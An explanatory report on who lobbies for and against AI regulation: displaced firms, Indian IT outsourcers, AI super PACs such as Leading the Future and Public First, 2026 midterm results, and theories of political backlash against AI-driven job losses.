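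Some software companies want certain kinds of regulation. Workday, which sells hiring and payroll software, has lobbied in several states for laws requiring companies to assess whether AI hiring tools discriminate. Critics considered its preferred bills too weak. Workday was already doing such assessments, so the rule would cost it little, while small competitors would find compliance more expensive. Customers worried about lawsuits might also prefer a supplier that already has the paperwork.

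### Why these firms may oppose strict rules

A company that sells AI products and also fears AI competitors has to weigh the revenue a rule would cost it against the revenue the rule would protect. Suppose a publisher earns $50 million a year from AI products and loses $30 million a year to AI competitors (both figures are invented). A rule that halves both amounts would cost the publisher $25 million and save it $15 million, so it would oppose the rule. If its AI products earned only $20 million, the same rule would cost it $10 million and still save it $15 million, so it would support the rule.

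The companies in this section have been moving towards the first case. In late 2025 Hasker said that Thomson Reuters would spend more than $200 million on generative AI that year and again in 2026, according to Morningstar. A rule that delays a company's AI products also delays its return on such spending. Rules on developers may also raise the company's costs, because developers can pass on the expense of testing and reporting in the price of their models.

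Its managers have another reason to keep quiet. Hasker spent an earnings call in February answering analysts who asked how he would protect the business from Anthropic. He could hardly call AI an opportunity and also ask Congress for protection from it. Chegg's managers had the same problem, but Hasker has growing sales to support his optimism.

Such a company will probably still support rules that hurt its competitors more than itself. For example, a rule that legal AI products must cite real cases would suit the owner of a large case database. Safety advocates might get support from these companies for rules on accuracy, records and liability in particular professions. Getting their support for limits on how capable models can become would be harder, since the companies plan to use those models.

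### Indian IT outsourcing

IT outsourcing is a major Indian export industry, and it is exposed to AI. Banks, retailers and other companies abroad pay firms such as Tata Consultancy Services (TCS), Infosys and Wipro to write and maintain their software. Clients often pay according to how many people work on a project, so they expect a smaller bill if AI lets half as many programmers do the work. The Indian technology industry earned about $283 billion in the year to March 2025, including about $224 billion from exports, and employed about 5.8 million people.

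The February sell-off reached India within a day. On February 4 an index of Indian IT shares fell about 6%, its worst day in almost six years, and Infosys lost about 7%.

Job cuts had started earlier. In July 2025 TCS said it would cut about 12,000 jobs, or 2% of its staff. Its chief executive blamed a skills mismatch rather than AI. Unions complained to labour officials, but the company went ahead, and its headcount fell by almost 20,000 between July and September. Wipro's later reductions were smaller, and none of these companies is close to a sudden collapse.

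By Callander's measures, this industry should be politically powerful. It has millions of employees, who live mostly in a few large cities such as Bengaluru and Hyderabad, and the country depends on its export earnings. Yet its trade body, Nasscom, has asked for simpler taxes, support for training and more freedom to develop AI, rather than limits on AI. In December 2025 a government committee proposed that AI developers should pay royalties for all the copyrighted material they train on. Nasscom had a seat on the committee and dissented, arguing that India should allow such training without payment.

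The Indian government has mostly given the industry what it asked for on tax. Its budget of February 1, 2026, two days before the sell-off, let many more IT companies avoid tax disputes by accepting a standard profit margin of 15.5%. It also offered foreign cloud companies a tax holiday until 2047 if they serve customers from Indian data centres, and proposed a committee to study, among other things, how AI affects jobs. The government's AI guidelines of November 2025 relied on existing laws instead of proposing a new one. Later in February 2026, Infosys announced a partnership with Anthropic, and OpenAI became the first customer of TCS's new data-centre business.

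Protection would do little for Indian outsourcers because most of their customers are abroad. India's parliament can't stop an American bank from replacing a team in Bengaluru with AI agents, and a limit on AI inside India would make the industry's own programmers less competitive. US rules could hurt or help the industry most. A bill introduced in the Senate in September 2025 would put a 25% tax on payments to foreign workers for services used by Americans, and the government has imposed a $100,000 fee on new applications for the H-1B visas that Indian IT companies use.

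India could instead compensate workers who lose their jobs, for example by paying for retraining. But it would have to find the money just as a major source of tax revenue was shrinking. New York, by contrast, could pay its taxi owners from a budget that depended very little on taxis.

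## Who pays to support or oppose AI regulation

Firms displaced by AI have given almost no traceable money to the American campaigns over AI rules. Most of the traceable money on both sides comes from AI companies, their investors and their staff. Many established companies outside the AI industry lobby on AI, but most of them are not collapsing, and public records don't show what they want.

### Lobbying on AI

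Paid lobbyists must report what they lobby the US federal government about. In *Generative Influence*, Tanglis and O'Grady (2026) searched these reports for mentions of artificial intelligence, self-driving vehicles or data centres. They did so for Public Citizen, a consumer group that wants stricter AI rules.

| | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| People who lobbied on AI | 1,332 | 3,570 |
| Share of all federal lobbyists | 11% | 26% |
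| Clients that lobbied on AI | Just over 300 | More than 1,000 |
| Lobbyists, counted once for each client | 1,672 | 6,110 |

Companies and their trade groups accounted for 82% of the 6,110 AI lobbyists, and unions, universities and advocacy groups accounted for the rest. The US Chamber of Commerce had the most, with 91, followed by Microsoft with 63, Meta with 55 and Intuit with 51.

Intuit, Adobe and IBM, which were among the biggest lobbying clients and later suffered in the software sell-off, had 140 AI lobbyists between them in 2025, or 2.3% of the total. But software firms like these mostly want to build on AI models rather than restrain them. None of the 31 biggest clients was in sudden collapse, and Chegg had ended its lobbying registration before 2025.

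The count misses some lobbying and exaggerates some. A company that reports lobbying on "energy infrastructure" may be lobbying about data centres, but the search won't find it. A lobbyist who mentions AI once in a long list of topics counts as much as one who works on nothing else. The reports also don't break down spending by topic, and filers don't have to disclose which side the client took. The American Hospital Association had 28 AI lobbyists, who could have been asking for money to buy AI, limits on its use, or both.

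### Leading the Future

Election spending is easier to assign to a side. Much of it goes through super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. The largest AI super PAC network, Leading the Future, launched in August 2025 and supports light regulation and federal rules that override state AI laws.

The Leading the Future network raised $80.8 million and spent $37.6 million of it on 50 races, according to Molly White's tracker of election filings (Citation Needed, *Leading the Future*). Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who founded the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, gave $25 million each. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave $25 million together. These four people provided 93% of the money. Brockman had planned to give another $25 million but withdrew, partly because of a revolt among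 OpenAI's staff, according to *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026).

By April, Leading the Future said that it and its affiliates had raised a much larger total, more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Its affiliates include a nonprofit, Build American AI, which doesn't have to name its donors. The nonprofit may have received much of the $59 million difference, though some of it could be pledges that donors never paid.

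### Donors who want stronger rules

Anthropic and its staff are the main known donors to Public First, a rival network that supports stronger safeguards. Anthropic gave at least $20 million to the network's nonprofit, Public First Action. Its employees gave the network's super PACs about $3.2 million, including $1 million from chief executive Dario Amodei, according to Citation Needed's *Public First*.

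*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic barred the nonprofit from spending its gift on elections. The restriction may make little practical difference, because the nonprofit can use Anthropic's money for other work and spend other donors' money on elections. The nonprofit gave one of the super PACs nearly $10 million in a single quarter, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026).

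Public First Action said in June that it had raised more than $80 million (Axios, *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*, 2026). If Anthropic had given only $20 million by then, other donors gave about $60 million, and the public doesn't know who most of them are.

Guardrails Alliance, a smaller group, launched in June with about $5 million from tech workers, unions and parents (Constantin, 2026, *Guardrails Alliance*). By October it had raised $11.7 million for its super PAC and nonprofit. It campaigned against candidates of both parties who were backed by the AI industry (Curi, 2026, *Guardrails Alliance launches push against AI-backed candidates*). Some Democrats complained that this could help elect Republicans who were less inclined to regulate AI.

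| Source of money | Known amount | Recipient |
|---|---|---|
| Andreessen and Horowitz | $50 million | Leading the Future |
| Greg and Anna Brockman | $25 million | Leading the Future |
| Anthropic | At least $20 million | Public First Action |
| Anthropic's staff, including Amodei | $3.2 million | Public First's super PACs |
| Tech workers, unions and parents | $11.7 million together | Guardrails Alliance |
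| Donors the public can't identify | Perhaps $60 million | Public First Action |
| Firms displaced by AI | None among the main listed donors | |

*The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026), by Campaign Legal Center, which campaigns against big money in politics, puts total giving by AI developers, executives and investors at more than $180 million, including gifts to nonprofits. According to Curi, safety groups and individual donors had spent $48 million on races by mid-October. That sum probably includes much of Public First's spending, so adding the two would count some money twice.

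Some safety donors gave in response to spending by Leading the Future, which AI investors fund. Jacob Eliosoff, who runs a cryptocurrency fund, told Curi he didn't want politicians to stay silent for fear of a rich and ruthless opponent. Displaced firms played no part in prompting these donations.

Leading the Future spent $37.6 million on election races, about 80% of Chegg's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. A collapsing firm like Chegg would find it hard to match that spending.

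### What the money achieved in the midterms

AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). More than a quarter of that went to one Democratic primary in New York. One of the candidates was Alex Bores, a state legislator who had co-written the RAISE Act, New York's frontier AI safety law. Leading the Future spent about $8 million opposing him, and Public First spent at least $13 million supporting him.

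Bores lost in June to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. Leading the Future kept one opponent out of Congress but did not gain an ally there. The fight may even have made other candidates pay more attention to AI, as Bores claimed afterwards.

AI super PACs then became more cautious. By late October they had put only 5% of their direct spending into contested general election races, by Sledge's count. The most Leading the Future spent on such a race was about $5 million, to support Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina. She lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline". The same day, voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 local and state ballot measures.

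Reports often combine AI and crypto spending, which makes the AI industry's losses look larger. *A crypto and AI money guide to election night* (White, 2026) reports that the two industries' super PACs spent $250 million, of which $170.5 million came from crypto. By the morning after the election, the side they backed had lost nine of the twelve competitive races that had been decided, according to *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026). Democrats also won both chambers of Congress, according to *AI and Crypto's Election Spending Spree Backfired Spectacularly* (Gil, 2026). Many Republicans would have lost regardless of who paid for their ads, so the results are weak evidence that voters punished candidates for taking AI money.

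High win rates are also poor evidence that the money works. Fairshake, the crypto network that Leading the Future is modelled on, backed winners in 86 of 93 races. But according to White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, it won all 74 races in which its candidate was already the favourite and only 10 of the 18 competitive ones.

### What the records can't show

Nonprofits leave the largest gap in the records because they can run advertisements about a candidate's record on AI without naming their donors. If an advertisement avoids phrases such as "vote for" or "defeat", the nonprofit only has to report its total income to the tax authorities once a year, according to the news site NOTUS.

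Even super PAC spending can be hard to follow. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) reports that Leading the Future routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies, and that a watchdog alleges this broke disclosure rules.

A displaced firm could have given to one of these nonprofits, or paid dues to a trade association that lobbies on AI. Federal filings also don't cover most lobbying of state governments, where much of the regulation happens. So the records can't prove that such firms gave no money. But nothing in the earlier cases suggests a large hidden campaign, and a firm that wanted sympathy from customers or politicians would have reason to complain publicly.

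### Callander's race

Callander describes AI regulation as a race between policymakers and a growing industry. Policymakers learn what harm a technology does mainly by watching people use it. But wider use makes the industry richer and gives it more political power. By the time policymakers know which rules they need, the industry may be strong enough to block them.

The companies that win this race may also hold back other AI companies. Callander expects early leaders to lobby for standards that suit their own technology, so later companies would have a reason to copy them instead of trying a different approach. A safer design might then never reach the market.

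Callander suggests two ways to help policymakers. One is to give power over AI to an independent agency before the industry can influence the agency's design. The other is to keep the industry politically divided, for example by separating the companies with the most money from those with the most jobs. Companies that lobby against each other may also reveal information about the technology that they would otherwise keep secret.

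The AI industry already seems somewhat divided, since OpenAI's president and Anthropic's chief executive funded opposite sides in the 2026 elections. But both companies gain if AI spreads. The division may help policymakers pass testing or transparency rules, but it may help much less with a rule that would shrink the whole industry.

### Displaced firms as a counterweight

Callander doesn't discuss firms that lose business to AI. They seem like natural opponents of the AI industry, but they lose the money and staff they would need to oppose it as AI companies gain both.

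Suppose policymakers can regulate an industry as long as its political strength is below 100, on an invented scale. The AI industry starts at 20 and grows by 50% a year, so it passes 100 in about four years. If displaced firms add 50 to the policymakers' side, the AI industry needs a strength of 150 to block regulation, which takes about five years. The displaced firms' support therefore delays that point by only about a year, even if they don't weaken in the meantime.

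Displaced firms may be more useful as sources of information. A translation agency has examples of serious mistakes in machine translations, and a publisher can measure how many readers it lost. Policymakers would have to allow for the firms' motives, but they could learn about some harms sooner. This would help in Callander's race even if the firms had no money to give.

Hospitals, large publishers and software companies could afford to oppose AI companies for years, but many of them want to use AI themselves.

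### Bootleggers and Baptists

The economist Bruce Yandle introduced the phrase "bootleggers and Baptists" in 1983 to explain why some regulations have unlikely supporters. Baptists wanted laws against selling alcohol on Sundays for moral reasons. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, liked the same laws because they closed the legal sellers for a day. A politician could do what the bootleggers wanted while giving the Baptists' reasons. The two groups didn't have to cooperate.

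Andreessen applied the "bootleggers and Baptists" idea to AI in 2023. He described people who sincerely fear AI as the Baptists and AI executives who want protection from competitors as the bootleggers. Critics now make a similar complaint about Anthropic's support for regulation. Displaced firms could also be bootleggers, but the analogy fits them less well because they and safety advocates usually want different rules.

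Safety groups still have reason to ally with threatened industries, which have lobbyists, local employers and members in districts where safety groups have no contacts. These industries can also reach politicians who distrust warnings about catastrophic AI but care about a hospital or newspaper in their district. An alliance is easiest when both groups only want to block something. Musicians and safety advocates, for example, could oppose the moratorium on state AI laws together without agreeing on what the states should do.

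The risks are greater when the allies have to write a law together. The industry's lobbyists may lose interest in the rest of the law once they get the clause they need. Politicians may also grant the narrow request and feel they have dealt with AI, much as California's governor signed actors' bills on digital replicas but vetoed SB 1047, which many in Hollywood supported. And AI companies can buy off an industry with a licensing deal, which wouldn't satisfy someone who fears a catastrophe.

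An alliance with threatened industries could also damage safety advocates' reputation. If advocates help lawyers keep cheap legal advice off the market, AI companies can plausibly say that safety is an excuse for protectionism. Much of the harm would fall on people who can't afford a lawyer. Safety advocates would probably do better to join these industries on particular votes, especially against preemption, than to adopt all their demands.

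### Professions that got limits early

Licensed professions have obtained limits on AI without first losing their customers. In August 2025, Illinois banned companies from offering therapy by AI, with fines of up to $10,000 per violation. Licensed therapists may still use AI for administrative work, but not to make treatment decisions or conduct therapy. The Illinois branch of the National Association of Social Workers supported the law.

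Therapy was not in decline in Illinois, and many Americans who want it struggle to find it. The Illinois law is close to a real case of bootleggers and Baptists, because it protects therapists' work and also responds to sincere worries about chatbots encouraging self-harm. The state already licensed therapists and had a department to enforce the rules, so legislators could add rules on AI to an existing system.

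Other health professions have won narrower rules. California's medical association sponsored a 2024 state law that stops health insurers from using AI alone to decide that a treatment is unnecessary. In 2025, Oregon barred AI systems from using titles such as "registered nurse".

These laws fit Baldwin and Robert-Nicoud's argument that professions that control entry have reason to lobby even while they are doing well. But the laws may not keep customers from leaving. The Illinois law, for example, covers services that companies present as therapy, so therapists could still lose clients who prefer to discuss a divorce with a general chatbot.

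### Longshoremen and other incumbents

Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argues in *The AI Takeoff Political Economy* that incumbents can resist automation. His example is US dockworkers, or longshoremen, whose union blocked port automation even though it promised wider economic gains and rival countries had already automated their ports. Leicht expects AI to create many "powerful AI longshoremen", because it threatens people who are richer, more numerous and more visible than dockworkers.

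Some groups threatened by automation have more power to resist it than others. Dockworkers went on strike for three days in October 2024 and closed ports from Maine to Texas. President-elect Trump then backed them against automation, and their 2025 contract limited it and raised wages by 62% over six years. They won because ships couldn't unload without them. Doctors have similar power as long as the law requires their signature. Chegg didn't, because students would have used a chatbot if it had stopped answering questions.

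Port employers wanted the automation that their workers resisted. In a collapsing firm, the owners and workers are on the same side, but they can't strike against a competitor.

### What could turn job losses into a backlash

Failing firms may affect politics more through news coverage of their closures than through their own lobbying. Leicht predicted on the podcast ChinaTalk in 2026 that some companies would fail and blame AI, and that the loss of perhaps 20,000 jobs would become a national story. Politicians in both parties would have reason to spread the story because it fits existing complaints about technology billionaires and distant elites. Leicht thought it would be especially powerful if the people laid off were young office workers, because many parents hope their children will get such jobs.

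A collapse could be blamed on AI even if AI wasn't the main cause. Getty Images' bankruptcy has already appeared on a list of companies harmed by AI, although debt was the main cause. But most of the collapses so far have been too small to test Leicht's prediction. Chegg's four rounds of layoffs from June 2024 to October 2025 cut 1,396 jobs, about 7% of 20,000.

The political scientist Andy Hall sets a much higher threshold in Free Systems' *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity*, published in May 2026. Hall defines a backlash as demands for concrete, punitive policies, and expects one if unemployment rises by at least two percentage points and people blame AI. Recent estimates suggest that the president's party loses about one point of the vote for each extra point of unemployment. Losing two points would have been enough to change the result in 2024. Hall admits that the two-point threshold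 is arbitrary.

Two percentage points of unemployment is about 3.4 million Americans, 170 times Leicht's 20,000. The disagreement is mostly about whether voters respond to the state of the economy or to a vivid example. Hall accepts that people react to job losses among friends and neighbours as well as their own, which brings the two views somewhat closer. But a Fox News poll in April 2026 found that at most 1% of Americans named AI as the country's most important issue, even after many news stories about AI and jobs.

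The November votes against data centres came without the jump in unemployment that Hall was waiting for. They were concrete demands to stop something the AI industry wanted, so they are some evidence against Hall's view that a backlash was still far off. But Hall had already suggested that opposition to data centres might have more to do with people disliking large construction projects near their homes. If so, the votes are weak evidence of how people would react to losing jobs.

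Hall thinks collapsing firms will matter little until job losses are widespread. Economists in a survey he cites expected unemployment of only 6% in 2030 even if AI advanced rapidly, which is less than two percentage points above the rate in early 2026. Job losses might therefore not become widespread enough to meet Hall's condition this decade, although one large bankruptcy could meet Leicht's condition.

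### How politicians talk about AI and work

Politicians have so far shown little interest in compensating people who lose out to AI. Chueri and Törnberg (2026), in *Meeting the Coming Wave*, studied about 1.5 million speeches in 33 national parliaments from January 2023 to April 2026. They searched for terms related to AI and automation in many languages, which produced 19,411 speeches, then used a language model to pick out the 5,317 about AI and work.

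The model also recorded whether each speaker saw AI as a threat or an opportunity for workers, and what the speaker wanted to do about it. Its input did not include the speaker's party. To check the model's labels, a researcher coded 538 speeches by hand. The two sets of labels matched in 97.8% of cases on whether a speech concerned AI and work. The model was somewhat less accurate on the finer categories.

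| Proposed response | Share of all responses mentioned |
|---|---|
| Support for adopting AI and investing in it | 55.2% |
| Regulation or restriction | 21.8% |
| Training | 20.6% |
| Compensation, such as income support or shorter hours | 2.3% |

Parties disagreed mainly about whether AI was a threat. About 90% of radical-left speeches that took a clear view called AI a threat, while centre-right and radical-right parties mostly called it an opportunity. The radical right's position is surprising, because workers at risk from automation are more likely to vote for it. Social democrats mentioned threats and opportunities about equally often, but still favoured adoption over restriction. Governing parties were more positive about AI than opposition parties, even after allowing for ideology.

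Chueri and Törnberg suggest that compensation is rare because there are not yet enough clear losers to demand it. The taxi cases support this, since governments paid owners only after the owners had suffered large losses and could show them. But the study covers workers rather than failing firms, and speeches in parliament are a poor guide to what lobbyists ask for in private. The study also ended in April 2026, before the fight over Bores and the votes on data centres.

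AI and work also remained a minor topic, rising from about 0.2% of all speeches in 2023 to 0.6% in early 2026. Most parties have therefore said very little about it, and could still easily change their position if a large employer collapsed and blamed AI.
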